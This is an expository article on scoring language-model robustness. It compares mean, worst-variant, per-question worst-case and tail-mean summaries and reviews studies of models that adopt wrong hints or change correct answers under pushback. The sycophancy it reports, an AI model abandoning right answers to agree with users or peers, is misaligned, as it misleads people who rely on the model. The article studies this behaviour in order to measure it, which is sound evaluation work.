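# Worst-case and average-case robustness in the evaluation of language models

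## Mean and worst-case robustness scores

Robustness is the degree to which a language model keeps its performance when its input changes in ways that should not affect the right answer. Evaluators usually measure performance on a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with known answers, and most benchmarks contain each task in a single wording. People who use a model word the same request in many ways, add irrelevant details, and sometimes include a wrong idea about how to solve it. To measure the effect of this variation, evaluators produce several versions of every task and run the model on all of them. They can summarize the resulting grid of results by its average or by its worst part, and the two summaries can differ widely.

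### A grid of results

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested Phi-4, a model with publicly available parameters, on several rewordings of a problem from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics. The problem is to find the total thickness of four books. The first is 31 mm thick, the second 50 mm, the third 5 mm thinner than the second, and the fourth twice as thick as the first, so the answer is 188 mm. Phi-4 answered correctly when given the original problem, a politely phrased version and a version set in an artist's studio. When the rewording split the problem into a series of smaller questions, Phi-4 replied that it did not have enough information.

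None of those versions contains bad advice. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of bad advice by adding a confident but wrong suggestion to a task without changing the task or its grading. For the books problem, the suggestion might be "I'm fairly sure the third book is 55 mm thick." A model that accepts this will answer 198 mm.

Each of these versions is a prompt variant, which the evaluator produces by rewording an original test input or by adding text or misleading advice to it. The variant set is the stated collection of variants that a score covers. The table shows five questions under four variants, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first row matches Phi-4's answers to the books problem, except under D. That entry and all the other rows are hypothetical.

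| Question | Original | A: polite | B: story setting | C: sub-questions | D: wrong hint | Mean of A–D | Lowest of A–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (books) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 75% | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| Score | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 65% | 20% |

Write $s(q,v)$ for the entry in row $q$ and column $v$, $N$ for the number of questions and $K$ for the number of variants, not counting the original. The score of a variant is its column average,

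$$S(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q} s(q,v),$$

and $S_0$ is the score on the original inputs. Where graders give partial credit, an entry can be any number between 0 and 1 and the formulas stay the same.

### Behaviour and lost performance

Three quantities describe what happens under a single variant. The compliance rate is the share of trials in which the model goes along with a misleading input. It records behaviour. The performance drop and the relative drop record lost performance, and an evaluator can compute both without knowing why the model failed. With $h(q,v)=1$ when the model goes along with the misleading input and 0 when it does not,

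$$C(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_q h(q,v), \qquad D(v) = S_0 - S(v), \qquad R(v) = \frac{S_0 - S(v)}{S_0}.$$

Only column D contains a misleading input, so only it has a compliance rate. Suppose the model adopted the hint on question 2, argued against it on question 3 but then made its own mistake, and failed question 5 as it had failed the original. The compliance rate is then one in five, or 20%. The performance drop is 40 percentage points, and the relative drop is 50%.

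Tests differ in what they count as compliance. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, reported a compliance rate on four benchmarks and counted a different behavior on each, including accepting a false premise in a question, agreeing with incorrect feedback, and producing a harmful response on request. Agreeing with incorrect feedback is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated view even when the view is wrong. Wu and colleagues tested agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools. They had a second language model read the record of each run and mark the steps where the agent explicitly followed the bad suggestion, while the benchmark's own grader scored the outcome separately. Measuring compliance therefore requires interpreting the model's conduct in a way that measuring a performance drop does not.

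The choice between points and proportions can reverse a ranking. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, misleading suggestions took Gemini 3.1 Pro from 77.2% to 68.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to repair, and from 46.8% to 41.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The software benchmark shows the larger loss in points, 8.4 against 5.3. In relative terms the exam comes out slightly worse, at 11.2% against 10.9%. (Wu and colleagues write a loss as a negative number; the sign here is the other way round.)

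They also compute the relative drop on only the tasks that the agent originally solved, to isolate the effect of the advice. In column B, the model lost question 3 and gained question 5, so its score equals the original score and the drop is zero. Among the four questions it had originally solved, it lost one, a drop of 25%. The restricted figure keeps gains from cancelling losses, but it also counts a loss when the model solved the original question by luck and then missed the variant.

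### Four summaries of the same grid

The mean over variants is the plain average of the column scores:

$$M = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{v} S(v).$$

The mean score in the table is 65%, 15 points below the original score. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues define the same quantity over a set of paraphrased instructions and recommend it to developers reporting a new model's results, partly because it reduces the effect of outliers. They recommend the maximum for someone building one fixed instruction into a product, since that person can pick the best wording and keep it. Neither the mean nor the maximum suits an evaluator who is concerned with outliers.

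The worst variant is the single variant, applied to the whole test set, with the lowest score:

$$W = \min_{v} S(v).$$

Variant D has the lowest score, 40%. Because $S_0$ is the same for every column, the variant with the lowest score also has the largest performance drop, which is 40 points here.

A per-question worst case reverses the order of the two operations. It takes the minimum inside each row first and averages afterwards:

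$$Q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q}\min_{v} s(q,v).$$

When answers are either right or wrong, the per-question worst case is the share of questions that the model answers correctly under every variant. In the table, only question 4 meets this condition, so the score is 20%, although the model scored at least 40% under each single variant. Thakur and colleagues use this score and count the original wording as one of the variants. The score then equals the original score minus the share of questions that the model answered correctly in the original wording but incorrectly under at least one other variant, which in the table is 80% minus 60%. On 500 GSM8K problems, Phi-4 scored 93.4% with the original wordings and 38.2% by this measure, so it answered 55.2% of the problems correctly at first but incorrectly under at least one rewording. The pipeline selected rewordings to fit each problem (a unit conversion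 needs a unit), so many of them exist for only some problems. The per-question worst case can still include these rewordings, whereas the worst-variant score requires each variant to apply to the entire test set.

In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) prepared ten paraphrases of each user request. A judge model estimated how likely the answer to each wording, including the original, was to beat a reference model's answer. The worst-case score is the lowest of the eleven estimates for each request, averaged over all requests. Llama-2-70B-chat had a worst-case score of 9.38%, compared with a mean of 29.18% over all wordings.

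The tail mean is a compromise between an average and a minimum. It is the average result among the worst-affected fraction $\alpha$ of variants or questions. For variants, sort the column scores from lowest to highest as $S_{(1)}, S_{(2)}, \dots$ and average the first $m = \lceil \alpha K \rceil$ of them:

$$T_\alpha = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_{(j)}.$$

The tail mean over the worst half of the variants is the average of 40% and 60%, which is 50%. With $\alpha = 1$ the tail mean is the ordinary mean, and with $m = 1$ it is the score on the worst variant. An evaluator can also compute a tail mean over questions. The worst 40% are questions 5 and 3, with row means of 25% and 50%, so the tail mean is 37.5%. Sorting questions by how much the score drops from the original form to the variants would pick out different ones, because the model does better on the variants of question 5 than on its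 original form, even though question 5 has the lowest row mean.

The per-question worst case can never exceed the score of the worst variant. Take any column, say D. In each row the lowest entry is at most the entry under D, because D is one of the entries that the minimum runs over. Averaging down the rows keeps that order, so $Q \le S(D)$. The same argument works for A, B and C, so $Q$ is no higher than the lowest column score. Since a minimum cannot exceed an average of the same numbers,

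$$Q \le W \le M.$$

The score on the worst variant equals the per-question worst case when one variant gives the lowest result on every question. The two are furthest apart when the model fails different questions on different variants. If each of 100 variants makes the model fail a different 1% of the questions, the model scores 99% on every variant, but its per-question worst case is zero.

### Origin in adversarial machine learning

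This way of scoring is older than its use on language models. It comes from adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs that somebody has altered to make a model fail. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) put it in the form that later work took over. The evaluator first specifies the attack model, a precise definition of the alterations that the model ought to withstand. The usual measure of risk, the expected loss over the data, then gets a maximum inside it:

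$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in \mathcal{A}(x)} L(x',y)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the set of allowed alterations of the input $x$, $y$ is the correct answer and $L$ is the loss. With error in place of loss, that is the per-question worst case. In practice many papers listed one error rate for each attack method and compared defences by the largest, which corresponds to the worst variant. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, argued for taking the maximum at each example first, because the older habit can understate the true worst-case error by an amount that approaches 100% as the number of attacks grows. The example with 100 variants shows how. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gave the same advice, but added that the single worst attack often comes very close to the per-example figure. That is plausible for attacks strong enough to break nearly everything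 they touch, and there is less reason to expect it of mild rewordings that each trip the model on different questions.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark suite known as HELM, brought the per-question form to language models. Its robustness score is the model's worst performance across several transformed versions of each test instance. The transformations that preserve meaning are natural and fairly mild, such as altered capitalisation and common misspellings. HELM left out adversarial search, which its designers judged infeasible at that scale because it needs many queries to the model, each adapted to earlier answers.

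### Worst among which variants

"Worst case" means worst within a stated set of variants. Removing column D from the table raises the score of the worst variant from 40% to 60%, the per-question worst case from 20% to 40%, and the mean from 65% to about 73%. In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) tested models with ten ordinary prompts and reported the mean, minimum and maximum accuracy. One prompt sharply lowered every model's accuracy on two of the three benchmarks, although they had not written it to cause trouble. They left it out of the analysis to avoid exaggerated claims. This is reasonable for describing typical variation, but it discards the result that a worst-case score is meant to capture.

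Adding a variant can lower a worst-case score but cannot raise it, so the score should be reported with the number of variants. Thakur and colleagues used 3 to 92 rewordings per problem in their experiments, with an average of 20.2.

A rewording that accidentally changes the correct answer barely changes a mean over twenty variants, but it can make the model fail the question in a per-question worst case. Mizrahi and colleagues had annotators check machine-written paraphrases before using them, and found about 90% correct on one benchmark and 84% on another. If one in ten unchecked variants were faulty, and the faults were independent, about 88% of questions with twenty variants would have at least one faulty variant.

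What the scores measure depends on how the evaluator obtained the variants. If the evaluator sampled them at random from a described source, such as a log of real requests, the mean estimates performance on that source, and the lowest score is the lowest seen so far, subject to estimation error. The paraphrases used by Mizrahi and colleagues are close to this kind of sample. A language model wrote more than 200 per task on average, and people filtered them.

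Hand-picked variants, like the ten prompts in *SCORE*, let different evaluators run the same tests on different models. However, neither the mean nor the minimum score on these variants supports a statistical claim about other wordings.

A search produces variants by repeatedly changing an input, based on the model's responses, until the model fails. A low score from a search proves that the allowed set contains an input this damaging, though a better search might find a worse one. The mean over searched variants is a poor measure of performance in ordinary use, because the search selects inputs that make the model fail. A search also produces different inputs for each model, which makes models harder to compare.

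The suggestions in *XYEval* show that the boundaries are not always clear. For τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, experts wrote the misleading beliefs by hand. For the other benchmarks, a language model that had seen the correct solution wrote a suggestion intended to mislead for each task, but it based these on the task rather than on the tested agent's failures. On Humanity's Last Exam, each tested model wrote its own misleading hints, so the five models compared faced five different sets of variants.

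## Why a mean compliance rate does not fix the largest drop

The inequality $Q \le W \le M$ means that the worst scores cannot exceed the mean, but it does not limit how far below the mean they can fall. A mean compliance rate is an even weaker guide to the largest performance drop, because it averages a behaviour over all variants, whereas the largest drop is a loss of accuracy under one variant.

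### One large drop among many small ones

If a model's mean performance drop over 20 variants is 3 percentage points, the drops add up to 60 points. Each variant could lower performance by 3 points, or a single variant could lower it by 60 while the other nineteen leave it unchanged.

If no drop is negative, the mean does limit how many variants can be very harmful. Write $\bar D$ for the mean drop and suppose that $n$ of the $K$ variants have a drop of at least $t$. Together they contribute at least $nt$ to the sum of all drops, which is $K\bar D$, so

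$$\frac{n}{K} \le \frac{\bar D}{t}.$$

Markov's inequality limits how many variants can have a large drop. If the mean drop is 3 points over 20 variants, at most six variants can have a drop of 10 points or more, at most two can have a drop of 30 or more, and at most one can have a drop of 60. No drop can exceed $K\bar D$, the number of variants times the mean drop, so the limit loosens as the variant set grows. With 100 variants, the same mean allows a model with an original score of 80% to get every question wrong under three of them.

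The guarantee fails if the model does better on some variants than on the original inputs, because such a gain counts as a negative drop and offsets part of the losses in the sum. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, put false health claims in front of questions from three datasets. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, lost 1 point on questions about biomedical research, gained 2 on medical exam questions, and lost 19 when classifying the attitude of tweets towards vaccines. These are three datasets under one kind of variant, but the arithmetic is the same. The mean drop is 6 points, so Markov's inequality would cap the largest at 18, but it was 19. Each dataset had only 100 questions, so the gain amounts to two questions and may be chance, but the bound fails whether or not the gain is real.

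An evaluator who can put an upper limit on the gains can still bound the largest drop. If no variant raises the score by more than $g$ points, the largest drop is at most $K\bar D + (K-1)g$, because adding $g$ to every drop makes them all non-negative. In the example with 20 variants, if nineteen variants each gained 1 point, the remaining one could drop by 79 points with the mean drop still at 3.

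Including harmless variants also lowers the mean without changing the maximum. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 56 open models on questions with two answer options. Eight framings endorsed the wrong option, for example as the opinion of an expert or of the user. Five control framings, such as stating the user's profession, endorsed neither. The rate at which models switched from the right option to the wrong one ranged from 17% to 55% over the eight misleading framings and stayed below 1% for every control. The mean over the eight is about 35%, and including the controls lowers it to about 22%, while the maximum remains 55%. De Marez and colleagues therefore measured each model's vulnerability by its switching rate under its most damaging framing.

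They also explain why one framing can do much more damage than another. Before any pressure, the model prefers the right option by some margin, which they measure as the difference between the log-probabilities of the two options. A misleading framing pushes this preference towards the wrong option, and the answer switches only if the push is larger than the margin. Suppose the margins on a set of questions all lie between 2 and 4. Four framings that each push by 1.5 switch no answers, and a fifth that pushes by 4.5 switches all of them. The average push is 2.1, which would switch only the answers with the smallest margins.

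### Compliance and lost accuracy

The performance drop depends on which answers change. For right-or-wrong grading, let $a(v)$ be the share of originally right answers that variant $v$ turns wrong, and $b(v)$ the share of originally wrong answers that it turns right. The score under the variant consists of the right answers that survive and the wrong ones that the model corrects:

$$S(v) = S_0\,(1-a(v)) + (1-S_0)\,b(v).$$

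Subtracting this from the original score $S_0$ gives

$$D(v) = S_0\,a(v) - (1-S_0)\,b(v).$$

The compliance rate does not appear in this formula. If a model accepts a wrong suggestion on a question it would have missed anyway, one wrong answer replaces another and the score stays the same. An agent may also follow bad advice for several steps, notice the error and still finish the task correctly. Both cases raise the compliance rate without adding to the drop.

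Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, measured both shares, which they call harmful and beneficial revision. A model answered a question, saw the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again. In one condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Qwen2.5-7B changed 31.6% of its answers, losing 4.1% of its right answers and correcting 55.6% of its wrong ones. By the formula, these changes would raise its score if it was originally below about 93%. In the same condition, Mistral-7B lost 51.7% of its right answers and corrected 24.4% of its wrong ones, which would lower its score if it was originally above about 32%. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B lost 95.5% of its right answers.

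A plain rate of changed answers does not show whether a model gave up right answers or wrong ones. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with and without a line in which the user pushes back. On arithmetic questions, a fairly confident opposing opinion made Claude Sonnet 4.6 give up its wrong answers far more often than its right ones, a difference of 51.1 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. Much of their other data concerns moral judgments, for which they did not treat any answer as correct. Those results measure how far a model's stated verdict moves, so they cannot be used to calculate a performance drop.

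Zhao and Yang found a smaller discrepancy of this kind. Under false health claims, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-nano each changed about 19.5% of their answers, but their mean drops were 6.0 and 8.0 points. With 300 questions per model, the two-point difference amounts to six questions, so these figures are more useful for illustrating the formula than for ranking the two models.

Both shares have to come from the same variant. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) also separates originally right answers from originally wrong ones, but pairs them with different feedback. To distinguish justified changes of answer from unjustified ones, it counts right answers abandoned after pushback that contains no new information, and wrong answers corrected after relevant evidence. An evaluator who put these two rates into the formula would calculate the drop for a variant that was never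 tested.

When pressure always favors a false answer, models usually lose more correct answers than they gain. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), such pressure lowered the accuracy of all six tested models, by 6.3 points on average. When a model changed its answer, it was about three times as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

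### Two models with opposite rankings

Two hypothetical models both score 80% on the original inputs, and each is tested on five variants with misleading advice. Model A complies with the advice 30% of the time under every variant. Model B complies 5% of the time under four of them and 90% under the fifth.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance, variants 1–4 | 30% | 5% |
| Compliance, variant 5 | 30% | 90% |
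| Mean compliance | 30% | 22% |
| Score, variants 1–4 | 56% | 76% |
| Score, variant 5 | 56% | 8% |
| Mean drop | 24 points | 17.6 points |
| Largest drop | 24 points | 72 points |

Model B has the lower mean compliance, but its largest drop is three times the other model's. Its mean drop is also lower, so an evaluator who measured lost accuracy instead of compliance but still averaged over the variants would rank the models the same way.

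The scores in the table follow from four assumptions: the models have equal original scores, complying always leads to a wrong final answer, a model is as likely to comply on questions it would have answered correctly as on the others, and a model that does not comply answers as it did originally. Under these assumptions, $a(v)$ equals the compliance rate $C(v)$ and $b(v)$ is zero, so the drop is $S_0\,C(v)$.

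The drop is proportional to the original score, so a model with a lower original score can lose fewer points. Model B's largest drop would be smaller than model A's 24 points only if model B's original score were below about 27%.

Let $p$ be the probability that the final answer is right after the model has complied, either because it corrected itself later or because the advice was good. The drop becomes $C(v)\,(S_0 - p)$. If model A never recovers, model B's largest drop is smaller than A's only if B reaches the right answer in more than 53% of the cases in which it complies. If both models recover equally often, the ranking stays the same until $p$ reaches 80%, where the drop is zero for both. Some recovery is realistic. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, the models regained part of the lost accuracy in a condition where they refined their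 answers.

A model may accept a wrong suggestion more readily when it was already unsure of the answer. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared compliance on questions that a model had originally answered correctly with compliance on those it had missed. It tested six models with and without written reasoning, and presented a wrong answer as either the user's or a professor's suggestion. Compliance was higher on the originally missed questions in 23 of the 24 comparisons, and the exception was GPT-3.5 with written reasoning and a professor's suggestion.

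Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning in writing, adopted the user's suggestion on 17.2% of the questions it had answered correctly and 45.3% of those it had missed. A model with these rates and an original score of 80% would comply 22.8% of the time overall. The formula $S_0\,C(v)$ gives a drop of 18.3 points, but compliance would lower the model's score by only 13.8, because the suggested answer was always wrong and adopting it on a missed question did not change the score.

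The example holds however strongly compliance depends on whether a model's original answer was right. At 30% compliance, model A could lose right answers on anywhere from 10% to 30% of the test's questions. The loss is 10% if the questions it complies on include every one it had originally missed. For model B under the fifth variant, the same reasoning gives a loss of 70% to 80%. Model B's largest drop therefore exceeds model A's by at least 40 points.

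Misleading text can also cause wrong answers when a model does not adopt its claim. Zhao and Yang describe a question to which the right answer was "yes". After a loosely related false claim about intensive care, three of the four models changed their answer to "maybe" and lost the point, though none of the three had endorsed the claim. If the text spoils a share $d$ of the right answers on which the model does not comply, the drop becomes $S_0\,[C(v) + (1-C(v))\,d]$. With $d = 10\%$, model A loses 29.6 points under every variant, and model B loses 11.6 under the first four and 72.8 under the fifth. This harm matters most where compliance is low, and even a model that never complies would lose 8 points.

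The mean in the table also depends on the choice to weight the five variants equally. If the fifth variant made up 1% of real requests and the other four made up the rest, model B's average compliance would be under 6%, but its largest drop would still be 72 points.

### Gains that hide losses

When a variant produces equal gains and losses, the drop is zero, as in column B of the earlier table. Over several variants, these hidden losses add up. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in their original wording. Under each of five variants, it gets a different ten of those 80 wrong and ten of the other 20 right. It scores 80% under every variant, but its per-question worst case is 30%, because it answers only 30 questions correctly under the original wording and all five variants.

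A model can gain only on questions it originally missed, so gains can offset at most 20 points of losses if the original score was 80%, and at most 2 points if it was 98%. Such cancellation is therefore a larger concern on hard benchmarks. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) documents cancellation when irrelevant text is added to the question.

Losses can also concentrate in one kind of question. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, models judged whether statements were truthful or deceptive, and false pressure pushed them towards "truthful". Under that pressure, the share of deceptive statements recognized fell from 73% to 55% for OpenAI's o3 and from 45% to 22% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Accuracy on truthful statements held steady or rose slightly, so none of the six models lost more than 8.5 points in overall accuracy. For someone who relies on a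 model to catch deception, the relevant losses are 18 points for o3 and 23 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A model that samples its answers at random will change some of them when it sees the same question twice, so not every changed answer is an effect of the variant. These random changes also cancel in the average. Evaluators need repeated runs to separate them from the changes the variant causes.

### Counting failures over many variants

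The per-question worst-case score can fall even when no variant lowers the model's accuracy. Suppose a model answers every question correctly with probability 0.95 under every variant, independently. Its expected score is 95% on each variant and on average. The probability that it answers a given question correctly under all $K$ variants is $0.95^K$, which is 77% for 5 variants, 60% for 10, 36% for 20 and 8% for 50. The evaluator would get the same numbers by asking each question $K$ times in its original wording.

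A low per-question worst-case score does not by itself show that any wording is harmful. Thakur and colleagues found a score of 38.2% for Phi-4, with about 20 rewordings per problem on average. A model would score roughly the same if it answered each of 21 versions correctly 95.5% of the time and failed at random. Phi-4's failures may well not have been random, but this score alone is not enough to tell.

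Independence is a strong assumption here. Suppose instead that the model always answers 90% of the questions correctly and has an even chance on each of the remaining 10%. Its mean score is again 95%. After 20 variants, the model has almost certainly failed each of the uncertain questions at least once, so the per-question worst case is about 90%, and adding more variants hardly changes it. In general, a model that scores 95% on each of 20 variants can have a per-question worst case anywhere from zero to 95%, depending on how much the failed questions overlap between variants.

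A model that complies with each misleading input 5% of the time, independently, will comply at least once on 64% of questions if each question comes with twenty such inputs. The 5% figure applies to a person who asks once, but the rate is closer to 64% for someone who can rephrase a request until the model complies.

### When the mean is a good predictor

The mean predicts the worst case well if the variants have similar effects. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the compliance rates over the $K$ variants (dividing by $K$). The highest rate cannot exceed the mean by more than $\sigma\sqrt{K-1}$. Model B has a mean of 22% and a standard deviation of 34 points, so the limit is $22 + 34 \times 2 = 90\%$, which is exactly its rate under the fifth variant. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 2 points, no variant's rate could exceed 26%. The same bound holds for performance drops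 and, unlike Markov's inequality, remains valid when some variants improve performance. The bound applies only to the variants that the evaluator ran.

The mean can also indicate which of two models has the higher maximum if a common susceptibility governs compliance across variants. Suppose that compliance depends on only two numbers, one for how susceptible the model is and one for how much pressure the variant applies, and that it rises with both. The more susceptible model then complies at least as often under every variant, so neither its mean nor its maximum can be lower than the other model's. An evaluator who knew the exact relationship could even calculate the maximum from the mean. Models A and B do not fit this pattern, because B complies less often than A under four variants and more often under the fifth.

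Some evidence suggests that different kinds of compliance have a shared component. Gao and colleagues identified a very small set of neurons, usually under 0.1% of a model's total, whose activity predicts false answers. When they amplified these neurons, compliance generally rose on all four of their tests, which ranged from false premises to harmful requests, although some models complied less at intermediate settings. One internal change can therefore affect several kinds of compliance together, but the experiment does not establish that such changes explain most of the differences between models.

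De Marez and colleagues found that models largely agree on which framings do the most damage. The median rank correlation between a single model's ordering of the framings and the pooled ordering was 0.93, where 1 would mean identical orderings. This agreement helps an evaluator choose which framings to test first, but it does not determine the size of the largest drop. If model A complied 31% of the time under the fifth variant instead of 30%, both hypothetical models would have the same worst variant and ordering, but model B's largest drop would still be almost three times as large as model A's.

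The results of Huang and Zhang suggest that models susceptible to one form of a given type of pressure tend to be susceptible to its other forms, but not necessarily to other types. They ranked ten models by how far their moral verdicts moved under each line of pushback. Rankings under three strengths of opposing opinion agreed with one another, with a mean rank correlation of 0.82, and so did rankings under three civil challenges that offered no opposing view, at 0.88. The mean correlation between an opinion ranking and a challenge ranking was −0.01. An average over several opposing opinions would have been of much help in predicting how the models rank under another opinion of that kind, but almost no help in predicting which models give way to a plain challenge.

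The drop in points implied by a compliance rate depends on the model's original score. *PARROT* (2025) reports nearly the same rate of following a false claim for GPT-4 and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B, 80% and 79%. GPT-4's accuracy fell 54 points, from 72% to 18%, while Gemma's fell 34 points, from 48% to 14%. Multiplying the original score by the compliance rate, $S_0\,C(v)$, gives drops of 58 and 38 points, slightly more than the actual ones. The relative drops, 75% and 71%, are much closer to each other and to the compliance rates. For models with unequal original scores, a compliance rate is therefore a better guide to the relative drop than to the drop in points, provided that complying nearly always produces a wrong answer.

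## Experiments with rewordings that keep the meaning

An evaluator can reword the instruction shared by all questions in a test, or reword each question separately. Mizrahi and colleagues reworded the shared instruction and found that swapping one paraphrase for another can change which of two models scores higher. Experiments that reword individual questions often report the worst case for each question, because the paraphrases of one question don't correspond to those of another.

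### Ten paraphrases of each request

Cao and colleagues objected that tests of shared instructions don't reflect how people write, because users rarely separate an instruction from the material it applies to. Their benchmark, RobustAlpacaEval, uses reworded versions of whole requests from a small, varied set of user queries. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and people checked and corrected them for meaning and fluency. A version of GPT-4 also wrote the reference answers and judged the models' answers against them, so a score of 50% means parity with that version.

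Llama-2-70B-chat scored 54.86% on the best wording of each request and 9.38% on the worst, a gap of 45.48 points. In one request, the task was to decide whether an email with the subject line "Dermatologists don't like her!" was spam. Llama-2-7B-chat classified it as likely spam under the original wording, and the judge estimated a 99% chance that this answer was better than the reference. Under a paraphrase, it classified the email as legitimate, and the estimate fell to 0.05%. Larger models gave better answers on average but were not more consistent across wordings. From the 7B to the 70B version of Llama-2, the mean score rose from 19.52% to 29.18%, and the standard deviation across wordings rose from 13.32 to 15.61 points.

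Part of the gap between the best and worst wordings comes from taking extremes. A judge's estimate for a single answer is noisy, so the highest and lowest of eleven estimates would differ even if every wording were equally good. For Llama-2-70B-chat, the average gap grows from 16.33 points with two wordings to 33.60 with five and 45.48 with all eleven. Cao and colleagues gave no error bars.

They also tried to identify the worst wording in advance. The three Llama-2 models shared the same worst wording on only 2% of requests, and the two Gemma models on 13%. Random picks from the eleven wordings would match on 0.8% of requests for three models and 9.1% for two, so the observed agreement is barely above chance. Access to the model hardly helped. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model, correlated with performance positively about as often as negatively. A small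 network trained on Llama-2-7B-chat's internal activations ranked pairs of wordings with accuracy close to chance. When asked to choose between the best and the worst wording of a request, Llama-2-70B-chat picked the better one 58.92% of the time, and the other three models tested stayed close to 50%.

Of the remedies tested, only voting raised worst-case scores substantially. When the three Llama-2 models reworded the requests into forms meant to suit them better, their mean scores fell by 10 to 14 points. Training them to respond alike to different paraphrases changed their worst-case scores by between −1.5 and +1.2 points. In voting, the model averages its next-word probabilities over all eleven wordings and writes one answer from the result. This brought Llama-2-70B-chat's worst-case score to 31.36%, slightly above its former mean, but left the 13B model's worst-case score 6.7 points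 below its former mean. Because all eleven wordings receive the same answer, the best and worst scores are necessarily equal. In actual use, the system would have to generate paraphrases of the user's wording and would need several times as much computation, and a different starting wording could still lead to a different answer.

### Four kinds of rewording

Thakur and colleagues named their pipeline BenchDrift and sorted its rewordings into four kinds:

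- Linguistic changes affect style, for example by making a problem more polite or retelling it as a story.
- Referential changes rename the people and objects in it.
- Pragmatic changes give it a different setting, such as a chef's kitchen or a farmer's market.
- Structural changes reorganise the text, for example by splitting the problem into sub-questions, reversing its paragraphs or adding whitespace.

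One language model, Mistral-Large, wrote the rewordings. A second, GPT-OSS-120B, discarded those it judged to have changed the correct answer, and a third, Llama-3.3-70B, graded the responses. Eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters answered 500 problems from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and MATH-Hard (harder mathematics problems with several steps).

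Besides the worst case, Thakur and colleagues report a best case, which counts a problem as correct if the model solves it under at least one wording. Phi-4's best case on GSM8K is 99.2%, 61 points above its worst case. Over all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the best and worst cases differ by 74.7 points on average. This figure is also the average share of problems that a model solved under some wordings but not others.

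The share of originally right answers that became wrong depended on the rewording. Pooled over all models and benchmarks, it was 48.9% for splitting a problem into sub-questions and 11.7% for adding whitespace. It was 19.6% when the rewording kept the problem at about its original length and 34.7% when it more than doubled the length. Even when models had been very confident in their original answers, as measured by the probabilities they gave to their own words, 18.5% of those answers became wrong.

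### Testing the worst case against chance

Random errors alone would lower Phi-4's worst-case score by an amount that depends on the number of versions of each problem. Thakur and colleagues report an average of 20.2 rewordings per problem, but give "roughly 13" in a later analysis of cost. Counting the original wording, that makes about 21 or 14 versions. The table shows the worst-case score each model would have if it failed each version independently, with a probability equal to its error rate on the original wording.

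| Model and benchmark | Original score | Independent errors, 14 versions | Independent errors, 21 versions | Reported worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, GSM8K | 94.8% | 47.3% | 32.6% | 38.0% |
| Phi-4, GSM8K | 93.4% | 38.4% | 23.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 87.6% | 15.7% | 6.2% | 27.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82.6% | 6.9% | 1.8% | 18.8% |
| Phi-4, MMLU | 80.6% | 4.9% | 1.1% | 21.4% |

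For the two strongest models on GSM8K, random, independent errors alone would produce a worst-case score about as low as the reported one. Phi-4's loss of 55 points is therefore no evidence that any rewording made the problems harder for it. In the other rows, the worst-case scores are higher than independent errors would produce, so those models must fail repeatedly on the same questions.

The baseline is rough, partly because the number of rewordings varied from problem to problem, and an uneven spread raises the expected score under independence. If half the problems had 8 versions and half had 34, Phi-4 would score 33.9%, compared with 23.8% if every problem had 21. The calculation also assumes that Phi-4 is as accurate on the rewordings as on the originals. If its accuracy on the rewordings were 88%, independent errors over 14 versions would give a score of 17.7%. The reported 38.2%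 would then suggest that rewording lowers accuracy and that many of the failures fall on the same problems. The mean accuracy over all rewordings would show which account is right, but Thakur and colleagues do not report it.

The differences between types of rewording are better evidence that wording matters. Purely random failures would occur at about the same rate for every type, but the measured rates run from 11.7% for whitespace changes to 48.9% for sub-questions. The whitespace rate shows how much disturbance almost any edit causes. The tested models answered each wording once at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next word. This removes variation between repeated runs of one prompt, but a few extra spaces can still change an early word and therefore the calculation that follows. The excess over whitespace, about 37 points, might be a fairer estimate of the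 harm done by sub-questions.

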